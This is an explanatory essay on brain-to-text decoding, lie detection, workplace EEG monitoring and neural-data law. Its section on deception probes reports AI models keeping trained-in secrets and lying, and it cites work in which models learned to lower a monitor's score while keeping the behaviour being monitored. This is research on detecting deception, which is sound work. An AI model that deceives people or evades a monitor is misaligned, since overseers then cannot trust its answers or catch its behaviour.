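Cooperation doesn't guarantee informed consent, however. Tang and Huth warn that using films for alignment can hide from participants what their data make possible. Someone who agrees to watch cartoons in a scanner may not realise that the recording can help decode language. A recording made for another purpose could also become alignment data years later, if the reference participants watched the same cartoons. The analyst would still need another scan of that person to decode, but an archive might already contain one.

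The shorter session could also make it easier to pressure someone into being scanned. Few employers or courts could make a person listen attentively to podcasts in a scanner for 16 hours. Watching cartoons there for an hour is closer to an ordinary medical appointment, and a person who would lose a job by refusing might agree to it.

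## Decoding language from outside the skull

The Texas decoder relies on blood flow, which changes too slowly to show individual letters, and the Stanford decoder needs electrodes inside the brain. MEG and EEG avoid both problems because they track changes within milliseconds from outside the skull. Researchers at Meta have used them to decode sentences as people type them. They released the first version of their system, Brain2Qwerty, in February 2025 and later published it in *Nature Neuroscience*. The second version followed in June 2026.

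### Typing without seeing the text

The first experiment involved 35 skilled touch typists in Spain. As Dolan (2026) describes in *Scientists at Meta decode typed sentences from brain activity*, participants read a Spanish sentence of five to eight words, one word at a time, waited 1.5 seconds and typed it from memory. As they typed, they saw no letters on the screen, only a small square that turned slightly with each keystroke, so their eye movements could not reveal the text. Twenty people wore an EEG cap and 20 sat in an MEG scanner; five did both. Metal interference spoiled one MEG recording.

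For each keystroke, the decoder uses half a second of the recording, starting 200 milliseconds before the key press. A convolutional network, with one layer fitted to each participant, predicts the letter. A transformer then revises the predictions using the whole sentence. A language model trained on Spanish Wikipedia scores each possible letter based on the eight characters before it. Lévy, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-to-Text Decoding*, multiply this score by 5 and add it to the logarithm of the transformer's probability. They use beam search to look for the best sentence, as the Texas team did.

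The team measured accuracy by the character error rate, which works like the word error rate but counts letters. For example, "RUESGIS" has two wrong letters out of seven compared with the Spanish word "RIESGOS" (risks), an error rate of 29%. Brain2Qwerty's average with MEG was also 29%, and the best participant's rate was 18%. With EEG the average was 65%, which rarely gives readable text.

One participant typed "RUESGIS" in a sentence with ten wrong letters, and Brain2Qwerty returned the correct sentence. The language model had fixed the participant's typos as well as the decoder's mistakes.

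A much simpler decoder shows how weak the signal is. Lévy and colleagues trained a linear model on a single moment of each recording, and it identified 22% of the letters from MEG and 16% from EEG. Always guessing the most common character would have scored 14%.

### Fingers or language

Typing a sentence means choosing words, spelling them and moving the fingers, and a decoder could use signals from any of these steps. Several analyses by Lévy and colleagues suggest that Brain2Qwerty uses signals from finger movement. When it got a letter wrong, it tended to choose a key close to the correct one, and confusion between keys correlated with their distance on the keyboard at 0.73. An algorithm also sorted the convolutional network's activations into two groups without being told which keys they came from, and it separated the left-hand keys from the right-hand keys. With ten groups, the division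 still followed the keyboard's layout.

The researchers concluded that the decoder relies mainly on movement signals, because an abstract representation of language would not be expected to put S next to D. They think higher-level processes also contribute, because decoding was worse for typing mistakes. Without the transformer and the language model, the error rate was 52% for correctly typed letters and 71% for mistyped ones.

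The evidence from typing mistakes is weaker than it looks. The team generally scored the decoder against the letter a person should have typed, so a decoder that tracked finger movements perfectly would be marked wrong on every mistyped letter.

The recordings do contain more than finger movements. Dolan mentions a companion study of the same data, in which researchers detected the brain planning words, syllables and letters before the key press. But nobody has shown that Brain2Qwerty could decode a sentence that a person only thinks, and logging keystrokes is a much easier way to find out what someone is typing.

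Reading experiments have a similar problem. *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (2026) describes a dataset from one person who silently read five words. Decoders identified the word 30 to 40% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The signal came from the visual cortex about 150 milliseconds after the word appeared, so the decoders may have detected what the word looked like rather than what it meant. The decoders did much worse when the person produced the words as inner speech.

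### Nine people for ten hours each

Zhang, Levy and colleagues (2026) describe the second version in *Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings*. They recorded nine people for ten hours each, using only MEG, and collected about 22,000 typed sentences. Unlike the first version, the second doesn't need the exact time of each keypress, which makes it more useful for people who can't type.

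*Text Without Typing* describes a decoder with three stages. First, an encoder turns the continuous recording into a string of characters, including spaces. An aligner then passes the encoder's vector for each character through a simple neural network, uses the spaces to group the results by word, and averages each group into one word vector. In training, the aligner learns to move the vector of a correctly decoded word closer to the vector for that word in Qwen3, Alibaba's language model, and away from the vectors of other words. Finally, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters receives the characters and the word vectors and writes a corrected sentence. The researchers fine-tuned a small set of added weights for each participant and averaged the sets across all nine.

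If the encoder outputs "thr car", a spelling checker would have only those letters to use. The aligner's vector for the first word can also reflect that the encoder scored E almost as high as R, which helps Qwen3 produce "the".

The word error rate was 39% on average and 22% for the best participant. According to The Decoder's *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text AI is closing the gap with surgical implants*, 28% of that participant's sentences were perfect and 47% had at most one wrong word. Meta's *From Brain Waves to Words* (2026) puts the share with at most one wrong word at more than half.

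| Output | Character error rate | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder alone | 28% | 55% |
| Encoder and a letter-based language model, as in version 1 | 26% | 43% |
| Full system with Qwen3 | 31% | 39% |

The encoder's mistakes are unevenly spread, so some words and some people are evidently much easier to decode than others. If each letter had an independent 28% chance of being wrong, the encoder would get only 0.72⁵ = 19% of five-letter words right, but on its own it got about 45% of words right.

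Qwen3 lowered the word error rate but raised the character error rate, because it writes fluent sentences even when the brain signal doesn't support them. For the participant with the worst results, it turned "cars are not allowed on this road" into "had she not fallen down the stairs". The letter-based model would more likely have produced gibberish. Qwen3 is probably the better choice for a patient, who can reject a wrong sentence, but an investigator who saw only the output would have no warning that the system had made the sentence up.

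Meta compares its average word accuracy of 61% with 8% for other non-invasive methods. The lower figure probably comes from the Texas decoder, whose word error rates were 92 to 94%. That decoder used fMRI recordings of people listening to stories, so part of the difference comes from the task. Typing requires a separate movement for each letter, while listeners may not move at all. Implants that decode attempted typing are still far more accurate. *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis* reports a word error rate of 1.6%.

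Meta also calls the second version capable of real-time decoding, but The Decoder reports that the system can't yet decode in real time. The models produce no text until the typing has finished (The Next Web, 2026).

### How much more recording could help

Zhang, Levy and colleagues found that accuracy improved log-linearly with the amount of data, meaning that each doubling of the recording time brought about the same gain. *Text Without Typing* gives two approximate points for the encoder: a character error rate of 50% with 20 hours of recordings and 25% with 90 hours. The line through them is

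E = 25 − 25 × ln(H/90) / ln(4.5)

where E is the error rate in per cent and H is the number of hours. Each doubling removes about 11.5 percentage points. At 180 hours the error rate would be 13.5%, and at 405 hours it would be zero.

The line must bend before then, because the error rate can't become negative and some of the noise won't go away. *Scaling Laws for EEG Decoding* (2026) uses a form that researchers first applied to language models:

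L(x) = c + Ax^(−α)

Here L is the test loss, x is the amount of data, c is the floor that L can't go below with any amount of data, and α sets how fast L approaches c. The same curve can also describe an error rate. The table uses three curves fitted to the same two points. The 15% floor is invented for the example.

| Assumed curve | 20 hours | 90 hours | 180 hours | 405 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
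| Log-linear | 50% | 25% | 13.5% | 0% |
| Power law, no floor | 50% | 25% | 18% | 12.5% |
| Power law, 15% floor | 50% | 25% | 21% | 18% |

All three forecasts assume the same scanner, the same typing task and a similar mix of participants. They are also sensitive to the starting points. The Decoder gives the encoder's final error rate as 28%, and using that figure instead of 25% would raise the log-linear forecast at 405 hours from zero to 6%. Accuracy hadn't levelled off at 90 hours, but that isn't enough to determine which curve is right.

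It also matters whether the extra hours come from more people or from longer recordings of each person. *Scaling Laws for EEG Decoding* cites one study in which adding participants improved EEG decoding more, and another, on decoding images, which suggests that data per person may matter more. If adding participants helps more, a company could improve its surveillance by recording more volunteers, without the target's help.

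*Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* describes the largest single-person example, a 2024 EEG study that recorded one participant reading aloud for 175 hours. The decoder chose the correct segment out of 512 candidates 48.5% of the time, and accuracy was still rising log-linearly with the amount of data. However, reading aloud moves the face and jaw, and scalp electrodes also pick up electrical signals from those muscles, so more hours of recording could make a decoder better at using muscle activity.

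### Scores a decoder can reach without a brain

In 2025 Stéphane d'Ascoli, who also worked on Brain2Qwerty, and his colleagues published an influential method for decoding words that people hear or read. It takes three seconds of brain recording from the start of each word and decodes all the words in a sentence together. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (Jayalath and Parker Jones, 2026) showed that the method did almost as well without any brain data.

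The method fails because the three-second windows overlap. If one word starts 0.2 seconds after another, the second window contains the same signal as the first, shifted by 0.2 seconds. A network can measure the shift to estimate how long the first word lasted, then use that length to guess the word, regardless of what the brain was doing. For example, a very short word is more likely to be "the" than "because".

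Jayalath and Parker Jones tested this on a person who had listened to about 80 hours of speech in an MEG scanner. The decoder chose among the 50 most common words, so chance accuracy was 2%.

| Input to the decoder | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| MEG, all words in a sentence together | 22.3% |
| Artificial signal, overlapping windows | 22.0% |
| Time between words only | 22.9% |
| Artificial signal, no overlap | 5.8% |
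| MEG, one word at a time | 9.5% |

The same effect appeared in 32 more people. The word-by-word score of 9.5% is therefore a better measure of what the decoder got from the brain than the 22.3% score.

Researchers usually check for this by shuffling the recordings and seeing whether the score falls, but the shuffle should change only the brain activity. Scrambling individual windows also destroys the overlap between them, so the score drops even if the decoder was relying on that overlap. Swapping in another continuous recording and cutting it at the original word times preserves the overlap, so a decoder that relies on it will still score well.

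The windows in the first version of Brain2Qwerty also overlap, because each lasts 0.5 seconds and people pressed a key about every 0.4 seconds. Its transformer could therefore learn from the rhythm of the typing, so its scores need the same control. The second version avoids this shortcut because it doesn't receive the time of each keystroke.

Researchers should also report, as with the Texas decoder, what the language model produces without brain data when given the same prompt and the same information about sentence length. Jayalath, Landau and Parker Jones said in *Unlocking Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* that no earlier non-invasive system had beaten chance on standard measures. That seems too strong, since the Texas decoder did better than text produced without brain data. Their own system's BLEU scores were 1.4 to 2.6 times those of earlier work. It extended recent word classifiers of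 the kind d'Ascoli's team had introduced, so timing may have contributed to its gains too.

The test sentences must be new as well. If 20 people type the same sentence and the decoder trains on 19 of the recordings, it can recognise the sentence in the last one without being able to decode anything else. Lévy and colleagues prevented this by keeping each sentence, and any similar ones, in either the training or the test data. But they had only 128 different sentences and reserved a tenth, about 13, for testing. The decoder's character error rate was 68% on words that never appeared in training. The second version's results are more convincing because its set of sentences is larger and more varied.

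Both versions were tested only on people who had also provided training data, and the first version contains a layer fitted to each person. This is acceptable for a patient who wants to use the device, but a claim that it could be used for surveillance would need results from people the system has never seen. Yang and colleagues also warn against pooling scores from different tasks, because picking a sentence from a list, recovering its gist and transcribing it exactly all produce text but require different tests.

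### Claims from Conduit and Sabi

Conduit, a start-up in San Francisco, wants to decode thoughts into text without surgery. It says it recorded roughly 10,000 hours of brain data from thousands of people in six months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Basement AI lab captures 10,000 hours of brain scans*. That is about 110 times as many hours as Meta used for the second Brain2Qwerty. But "thousands" means at least 2,000 people, so each person gave at most about five hours on average, half of what Meta collected per person. Conduit is in effect relying on the number of people to make up for short recordings.

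The company has described its helmet and its data collection, but it doesn't appear to have published an aggregate accuracy score. Without one, or any of the baselines above, outsiders can't tell whether its models decode thoughts. If participants speak or type the words that the models learn to predict, the models might rely on preparation for movement, as Brain2Qwerty mostly does.

In *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, Bashkansky (2026) explains why she joined Conduit as a founding researcher. She imagines herself in 2027, wearing a band around her head and looking at plots that an AI agent has made. The labels confuse her, and Conduit's model turns this vague reaction into a request to relabel the legend. She calls such scenes optimistic but highly plausible.

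A language model that could see the same plots might make the same request without any brain data. Bashkansky herself writes that the model would draw on its expectations about language and about what she might say. Researchers could test such a product by giving it the same screen with a recording from another moment. If the requests don't change, the band adds nothing. Some critics also object to Conduit on moral grounds, but their objection is stronger if the decoder works.

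Sabi, a start-up developing a brain-reading beanie, released a preview of a model called BrainLLM in December 2026 without accuracy figures. Ye and colleagues' fMRI system has the same name. Futurism's article on the beanie cites a paper in *Scientific Reports* that found the effectiveness of EEG-to-text models unclear because researchers had evaluated them poorly. Sabi may have solved these problems, but its preview provides no evidence that it has.

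### What produced the gains

The Brain2Qwerty experiments allow some fairly direct comparisons between possible causes of progress.

| Change | Comparison | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | EEG to MEG, version 1 | Character error rate from 65% to 29% |
| Architecture | EEGNet, an older network, to Brain2Qwerty on MEG | Error about 2.5 times lower |
| Hours | 20 to 90 hours, version 2 encoder | Character error rate from about 50% to 25% |
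| Other people's data | One person's data to all nine people's, median participant | Word error rate from 66.5% to 47.8% |
| Language model | None, letter-based, Qwen3 | Word error rate from 55% to 43% to 39% |

The large gap between the EEG and MEG results is strong evidence that the sensor matters, even though most of the participants in the two groups were different people. The architecture also mattered, but mainly when the signal was good. In the preprint, Brain2Qwerty's error rate was 2.25 times lower than EEGNet's with MEG but only 1.14 times lower with EEG.

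The effect of more data is harder to separate from the effect of more people. Training on all nine participants gives the model nine times as many hours of data as training on one, so the improvement doesn't show that variety among people helps in itself. The simple letter-based language model lowered the word error rate by 12 points, and replacing it with Qwen3 lowered it by only 4 more.

Zhang, Levy and colleagues also let three agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 edit the code and run experiments. The agents found training settings that worked for all participants and beat a standard optimisation method by a clear margin, according to The Decoder. On a more open-ended task, their changes crashed most of the runs. Using agents for this research is a more direct route from AI progress to better brain decoding than interpretability has provided, and newer agents may do better.

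The team credits deep learning, fine-tuned language models and AI agents for the second version's performance, but doesn't credit interpretability. Sorting the first version's activations by key helped explain what the decoder uses, but there is no sign that it made the decoder more accurate.

The work on timing shortcuts comes closest to an exception. After Jayalath and Parker Jones discovered the shortcut the older decoder relied on, they made it decode each word separately. Language models and repeated recordings then helped much more than before. On 100 sentences useful to patients, with a vocabulary of 92 words, the word error rate was 65.6% with one recording of each word and 36.6% with five. The system still had to be given the number of words and the time each one began. The researchers found the shortcut by changing the decoder's input, without probes, sparse autoencoders or activation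 patching. Still, their result shows that understanding a decoder can help improve it, and interpretability methods might reveal other shortcuts that are harder to guess.

### Taking MEG out of the shielded room

Repetition helps because averaging five recordings with independent noise reduces the noise by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. *Logit Averaging During Training Sets a New State of the Art* (2026) concludes from earlier work that noise still limits decoding from a single recording and that usable performance requires combining several. A patient can repeat a word to a device, but a passing thought can't be recorded five times, so surveillance would depend much more on better sensors.

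MEG sensors have to detect magnetic fields hundreds of millions of times weaker than the Earth's. Conventional scanners use superconducting sensors cooled with liquid helium, inside a room that blocks outside fields. Brain2Qwerty's first scanner had 306 sensors. The Next Web points out that such a machine fills a room and belongs in a hospital rather than a home, which makes secret use very unlikely.

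Optically pumped magnetometers could ease some of these limits. They shine a laser through a small cell of atomic vapour and measure how a magnetic field changes the light. They don't need liquid helium, so they can sit directly on the scalp instead of behind a layer of insulation. If the field weakens with the square of the distance, moving a sensor from 5 cm to 3 cm away from the active neurons makes the signal nearly three times as strong.

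Two results suggest that wearable sensors could work for decoding. In the silent-reading experiment, the wearable sensors performed in the same range as conventional MEG, though both were close to chance. Meta's team also found that the second Brain2Qwerty performed nearly as well with half the sensors, so a headset might not need hundreds of them.

i-SCOOP's *Brain2Qwerty v2 turns brain activity into typed sentences* treats the remaining obstacles as engineering and clinical problems. For the sensors this may be right, but they are difficult problems. Optically pumped magnetometers still need shielding from the Earth's field, and a wearer who turns their head in whatever field remains can create a signal much larger than the brain's. A wearable helmet would let a patient sit more comfortably in a shielded room long before it let anyone record people in an office. EEG headsets already work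 in an office, but with the same decoder they gave more than twice as many errors as MEG.

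## Lie detection and brain monitoring at work and in court

Some employers and police forces already use EEG headsets to detect a single state, such as drowsiness, or a sign that a suspect recognises a murder weapon. The headsets can't transcribe thoughts, but these tasks take far less information than decoding a sentence. Lie detection is also a yes-or-no question, and researchers have tried to answer it with similar classifiers in AI models and in people.

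### Deception probes on AI models

Safety researchers use linear probes to look for lies in a model's activations. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, built the best-known one in 2025. They took simple facts from an existing dataset and inserted each one as the model's answer under two instructions, one to pretend to be honest and one to pretend to be deceptive. They left out the last five tokens of each answer, so the probe might get the activations for "The blue whale is the" but not for the word that makes the sentence true or false. The probe had to predict from these activations which instruction the model had received.

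*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that the probe achieved an AUROC above 0.96 on tests such as concealing insider trading. AUROC is the chance that a random lie gets a higher deception score than a random honest answer, so guessing gives 0.5. The Apollo team also reported that the probe caught 96% of lies in a role-play test, with false alarms on only 1% of ordinary answers. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute and found that the released code had set the alarm threshold from single tokens instead of whole answers. After they corrected this, the probe caught 73.2% of the lies.

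Results got worse when the setting changed. Natarajan and colleagues used the same recipe on Google's Gemma 2 9B and tested it on questions that put the model under pressure to contradict facts it knew. The AUROC was 0.374, so the probe usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies. A probe trained with instructions about lying under pressure reached 0.697. No single probe did well on all ten datasets, and the best average was 0.721, compared with 0.689 for the standard probe. But on nine of the ten, probes trained on part of the dataset scored at least 0.993 on the rest. The activations in each dataset contain something that separates lies from honest answers, but it apparently varies across datasets.

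Cooney and colleagues also trained models to keep secrets. One model treats the user as a woman, for example by choosing feminine word forms when it translates her sentences into French, but denies knowing her gender when asked. The researchers kept only answers where the model's written reasoning showed that it knew the truth. The Apollo-style probe's balanced accuracy (the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared) fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52, close to guessing, on these trained-in lies. Training was probably not the only cause, since the probe did badly on the gender secret even when the secret came from a prompt.

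### What the probes respond to instead

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tried to find out what such probes track. They had models play characters such as a flat-earther, who answers basic questions wrongly. In the easier test, the true answers came from the ordinary assistant and the false ones from the character, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. In the harder test, both answers followed the character's prompt.

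They also built a test in which the correct answer breaks an instruction and the wrong answer follows it. The model has to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The correct answer appears as "(13)" and the wrong one as "[11]". The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

| How researchers trained the probe | Separate prompts | Same character prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
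| Facts under honest or deceptive instructions (Apollo) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Asking "Did you lie?" afterwards (Cooney and colleagues) | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false answers to the same prompt (DolusChat) | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Facts, plus orders to answer wrongly (von Klinski and colleagues) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The older probes apparently learned to detect disobedience, which usually goes with lying in a model trained to be honest. The new probe did well because its training data included cases where the obedient answer was false. Its perfect score on the last test is less impressive than it looks, since the researchers designed the training data to keep the probe from confusing disobedience with lying, but the improvement on the characters is evidence that the fix works.

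A model that knows the answer to a hazardous question may reply "I do not know the answer", just as a model that doesn't know might, so a probe can't detect the lie from its wording. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) report that a standard probe had an AUROC of 0.12 on a dataset made up mostly of such denials. They built a direction from the difference between questions the model could answer and questions nobody could. It separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two of four models, and narrowly on a third. But when they allowed false alarms on only 1% of honest answers, none of the six detectors tested caught half the lies on any model.

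However, *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that probes trained on far more data beat other monitors at catching sabotage by AI agents, and *Rift* (2026) reports that a deception probe transferred across model families and languages. Cooney and colleagues found that detection of prompted lies improved with model capability across 31 models. Better probes are clearly possible, but it isn't clear that they would catch a model that lies without being given a reason to.

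### Lie detection in people

Most fMRI studies of lying use much the same design as the Apollo probe. Researchers tell volunteers when to lie and when to tell the truth, then compare the scans. In one early experiment, volunteers held two playing cards and had to deny having one of them. In another, volunteers "stole" a ring or a watch and denied taking either.

Accuracy for individual volunteers has ranged from 69% to 100%. *Deceptively simple* cites an average of about 54% for people without equipment, based on nearly 24,500 judgements. In a 2016 comparison by Langleben and colleagues, fMRI experts were 24% more likely than polygraph experts to identify a number that a volunteer was hiding. *Integrating Brain Science and Law* points out that claims of 90% accuracy or more come from controlled tests with willing and fairly relaxed subjects.

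fMRI lie detectors may not be detecting lying at all. Hakun and colleagues asked volunteers to pick a number, then showed them a series of numbers. The chosen number evoked more activity in regions associated with deception, even when the volunteers just looked at it silently. Lying also usually takes more effort than telling the truth, so many lie detectors may have been detecting effort instead, as Feng, Hung and Hsieh warn in *Detecting spontaneous deception in the brain*. In *Distinguishing deception from its confounds*, Lee, Niu and colleagues (2024) tested for such confounds using games in which participants had a motive to deceive. They concluded that much of the predictive power of fMRI lie detectors comes from confounding processes.

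EEG recognition tests are designed to detect whether a suspect recognises details of a crime, rather than whether they are lying. The examiner shows the suspect the real murder weapon among several others and looks for the P300, a rise in voltage about 300 milliseconds or more after someone sees a rare item that means something to them. An innocent person should respond to all the weapons alike, unless they recognise the real one because they witnessed the crime or read about it in the news.

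fMRI and P300 lie detection tests are both easy to defeat. *Lying in the scanner* (2011) reports that fMRI detection accuracy fell from 100% to 33% when volunteers made tiny finger and toe movements to make the irrelevant items meaningful too. In a 2004 experiment by Rosenfeld and colleagues, a P300 test caught 82% of "guilty" volunteers, but only 18% of those who made secret responses to irrelevant items.

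Researchers have since designed tests that are harder to beat. *The effect of mental countermeasures* describes the complex trial protocol, which separates recognising the item from the volunteer's other task and has resisted several countermeasures. In *Countering Countermeasures*, Bowman, Filetti and colleagues (2014) present items so quickly that people barely perceive the irrelevant ones and have no time to respond to them deliberately. Someone can still defeat either test by refusing to look at the screen, but the refusal will be visible.

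AI models can also learn to evade detectors. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which models trained to lower a monitor's score did so while keeping the behaviour the monitor was meant to catch.

### Why researchers lack real lies to train on

A lie detector needs examples that researchers can confidently label as lies. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that the field lacks such examples for the cases that matter most. They distinguish levels of deception. A stick insect misleads predators without doing anything, and a dog may whine at the door because whining has got it into the garden before. A poker player bluffs to influence what the opponent believes. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named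 Alice is probably more like the dog than the poker player, and a detector that catches it might miss a model that plans to deceive.

Role-play is another problem, since a model told to play a liar may not intend to mislead anyone. A prompt can also change what a model treats as true, and then its false statement isn't a lie.

Volunteers in a scanner lie because someone told them to, the experimenter knows the truth, and little happens if they fail. An embezzler has chosen to lie, may have rehearsed for weeks, and is afraid. Rehearsal reduces the effort of lying, and fear can increase the effort of telling the truth. *Deception research today* describes an experiment in which people who lied more often during the test showed smaller differences in reaction time between lies and truths.

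Researchers can instead let people lie for their own benefit, but then they can't label each answer as true or false. Greene and Paxton paid volunteers for correctly predicting coin flips. In some trials the volunteers recorded their predictions in advance, and in others they said afterwards whether they had been right. Someone who claims to be right 90% of the time over many self-reported flips has almost certainly cheated, but nobody can tell on which flips. The volunteers who cheated also showed more activity in control regions when they gave honest answers, so a detector that relied on those regions might have flagged their true statements as lies.

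AI researchers have an advantage in detecting lies because they can ask a fresh copy of a model the same question without any pressure to lie and compare the answers, which is impossible with a human suspect.

Better decoding methods would therefore help less than one might expect. fMRI lie detection already uses classifiers much like probes, and a more powerful classifier trained on instructed lies would mostly get better at recognising instructed lies. Even a perfect decoder of inner speech could transcribe a well-rehearsed false alibi without revealing that it was false. Stress tests seem to be the part of AI research most worth copying. Neuroscientists could do what von Klinski and colleagues did with brackets and include many trials where telling the truth is disobedient or harder than lying. Work by Lee and colleagues goes in this direction.

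### Ten disloyal employees among 10,000

Suppose a company has a lie detector that catches 90% of disloyal employees and clears 90% of loyal ones. The company tests all 10,000 employees, of whom 10 are disloyal.

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disloyal | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Loyal | 999 | 8,991 | 9,990 |
| Total | 1,008 | 8,992 | 10,000 |

Only 9 of the 1,008 people flagged are disloyal, or about one in 112. In general, if p is the share of disloyal people, s the share of them the test catches, and f the share of loyal people it wrongly flags, then

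P(disloyal | flagged) = sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

For half of the flagged employees to be disloyal, the false positive rate f would have to fall from 10% to about 0.09%. Testing the flagged employees again would raise the disloyal share to 7.5% among those flagged twice, if the errors on the two tests were independent. They probably aren't, because someone who failed the first test from nerves is likely to be nervous the second time.

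The same test does much better on a group of suspects if half of them are guilty, since 90% of the people it flags would then be guilty. Mass screening is the worst use of a lie detector, but an employer willing to investigate a thousand people might still find it useful, because the flagged group contains nine times the usual share of disloyal people.

Real tests can be much worse than the invented one. Kozel and colleagues ran an fMRI test that caught every volunteer who had committed a mock crime but also flagged 67% of those who hadn't. At that rate, the company would accuse about 6,700 people. A high AUROC doesn't solve the problem. *AgentDecept* (2026) describes a probe that detects falsification by AI agents with an AUROC of 0.979. When the researchers limited false alarms to 1% of neutral turns, the probe caught only 18.9% of cases. At these rates, a test of the company's employees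 would catch two of the ten disloyal ones and flag a hundred loyal ones.

The false-alarm rate may also change outside the laboratory. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that it could rise to impractical levels when the detector's training data differed from the data it was later used on.

### Brain evidence in court

In American courts, people have mostly offered fMRI lie detection as evidence that they themselves were telling the truth. In *United States v. Semrau*, a psychologist on trial for Medicare fraud wanted to use scans by the company Cephos to show that he hadn't meant to break the law. One of the three scans indicated deception, a result the company attributed to fatigue.

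In 2010 the magistrate judge recommended excluding the evidence because the test lacked acceptance among scientists, a known real-world error rate and standards for how to run it. The trial judge agreed, and an appeals court upheld the decision in 2012. But the magistrate left open the possibility that courts might one day admit such scans even without a measured real-world error rate. Judges also rejected fMRI lie detection in a New York employment case in 2010 and a Maryland murder case in 2012.

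Police laboratories in India have tested suspects with a method called Brain Electrical Oscillations Signature profiling, in which the suspect wears an EEG cap and listens to statements about the crime. Its developers say it can distinguish remembering an experience from merely knowing about it. In 2008 a court in Pune convicted Aditi Sharma of murder in a judgment that cited her test results. Years after courts began to see such evidence, neuroscientists who reviewed the field knew of no peer-reviewed study of the method.

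In *Selvi v. State of Karnataka* (2010), the Supreme Court of India ruled that forcing anyone to undergo a brain test, a polygraph or questioning under drugs violates the rights to personal liberty and against self-incrimination. Courts can't admit the results even if the person consented, but they can admit evidence that investigators later find with the help of a voluntary test. Police therefore still have a reason to ask for consent, and a suspect in custody may find it hard to refuse. The court applied *Selvi* in *Amlesh Kumar v. State of Bihar* in June 2025, when it overturned an order that had accepted a police plan to question suspects under drugs.

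Police in the United Arab Emirates have reportedly used EEG recognition tests to obtain murder convictions. If so, courts there have accepted the kind of evidence that American and Indian judges rejected.

### EEG caps at work

Employers have had caps that detect drowsiness for over a decade. Mind Matters' *How Far Has AI Mindreading Come?* describes their use in Australian heavy industry since at least 2015 and on train drivers in China, where an alarm sounds if the driver dozes off. Brain waves differ greatly between waking and sleep, so even a noisy sensor could plausibly detect drowsiness. The Australian developer also found that workers were most tired between 2 and 5 a.m. and on their first night shift after a break, and employers can use this finding to adjust rosters.

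Claims about emotions are much harder to check. Mind Matters summarizes a South China Morning Post report on Chinese workers who wear caps with sensors all day while software looks for signs of emotional trouble. Jin Jia, a psychologist speaking for a government-funded project at Ningbo University, said that after a warning, the manager asks the worker to take the day off or move to a less critical post. The report is reasonable evidence that workplaces used the caps and that managers acted on the output. But the claims that the caps read emotions correctly and raise profits come from people with a stake in the technology, and Mind Matters doubts that outsiders can evaluate the profit claim.

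### Whether surveillance needs accuracy

A worker in Ningbo loses the day's work because of the cap's reading of her mood, even if the reading is wrong. If she can't see the data or appeal, she has to behave as though the cap works. According to Mind Matters, the workers resisted the caps at first and then accepted them.

The polygraph has survived for similar reasons. Aldrich Ames passed it twice during the years he sold CIA secrets to Moscow, and American security agencies still use it to screen staff. They find it useful partly because people who believe in the machine admit things. Since the 1970s, psychologists have connected volunteers to a fake lie detector to get franker answers. Innocent people have also confessed after failing a polygraph. Belief in the machine might help brain scans too, since *Deception research today* cites an fMRI study in which lies and truths differed more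 when participants believed a lie detector was on.

Inaccuracy does limit what a watcher can achieve. A company that acts on the test in the example above wrongs 999 loyal employees to find nine disloyal ones, and a spy who passes is safer than before. Fear of the test encourages loyalty only while people think loyalty protects them, so a test they know flags people at random gives them no reason to be loyal. Intimidation can make people talk, but it can't extract a secret from someone who stays calm and silent, whereas an accurate decoder might.

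Surveillance through fear works only if people believe the device is accurate, and convincing them is much easier than making it accurate. Progress in decoding can therefore strengthen this kind of surveillance even if employers' devices don't improve. Someone who has read that a scanner in Texas turned brain activity into stories has more reason to believe a manager who claims that a cap can detect disloyalty.

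## Laws on neural data

If an employer requires an employee to wear an EEG cap, her right to refuse it, see what it recorded or challenge the result depends on where she lives, and often on how the law there defines neural data. Chile gave brain activity special protection in its constitution in 2021. Six American states had passed neural-data laws by September 2026, while the European Union relies on its general laws on data and AI.

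### Chile and the Emotiv ruling

Chile's amendment requires the law to protect brain activity, and the information that comes from it, when new technology is used on people. It left the conditions for that use to later legislation, and the Supreme Court had to apply the amendment before Congress had set them.

The case concerned a consumer EEG headset from Emotiv, an American company. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the amendment, bought one and found that he couldn't export his recordings without a paid licence. Emotiv stored the recordings in its cloud and could use them for research after removing his name. The company replied that Girardi had accepted its terms and that the research data were anonymous.

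In August 2023 the court ordered Emotiv to delete everything it had stored about him, and told Chile's health and customs authorities to examine the headset. It held that a company that collects brain data for one purpose needs specific consent to use the data for research, even if the data are anonymized. People in Chile can bring this kind of complaint directly against a company or a public body. But the ruling binds only the parties, so other Emotiv users would have to bring their own cases.

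### What six American states protect

American legislators mostly added neural data to the lists of sensitive data in existing privacy laws. Montana instead amended its genetic privacy act, as LexisNexis reports in *Legislation Regulating Neural Data Picks Up Steam*. Colorado's rules took effect in August 2024, and California's and Montana's in 2025. Most of Connecticut's law took effect in July 2026, according to Spivack and Victory's *Neural Data State Tracker Chart* (2025). Delaware's law takes effect in January 2027 and Vermont's in January 2028.

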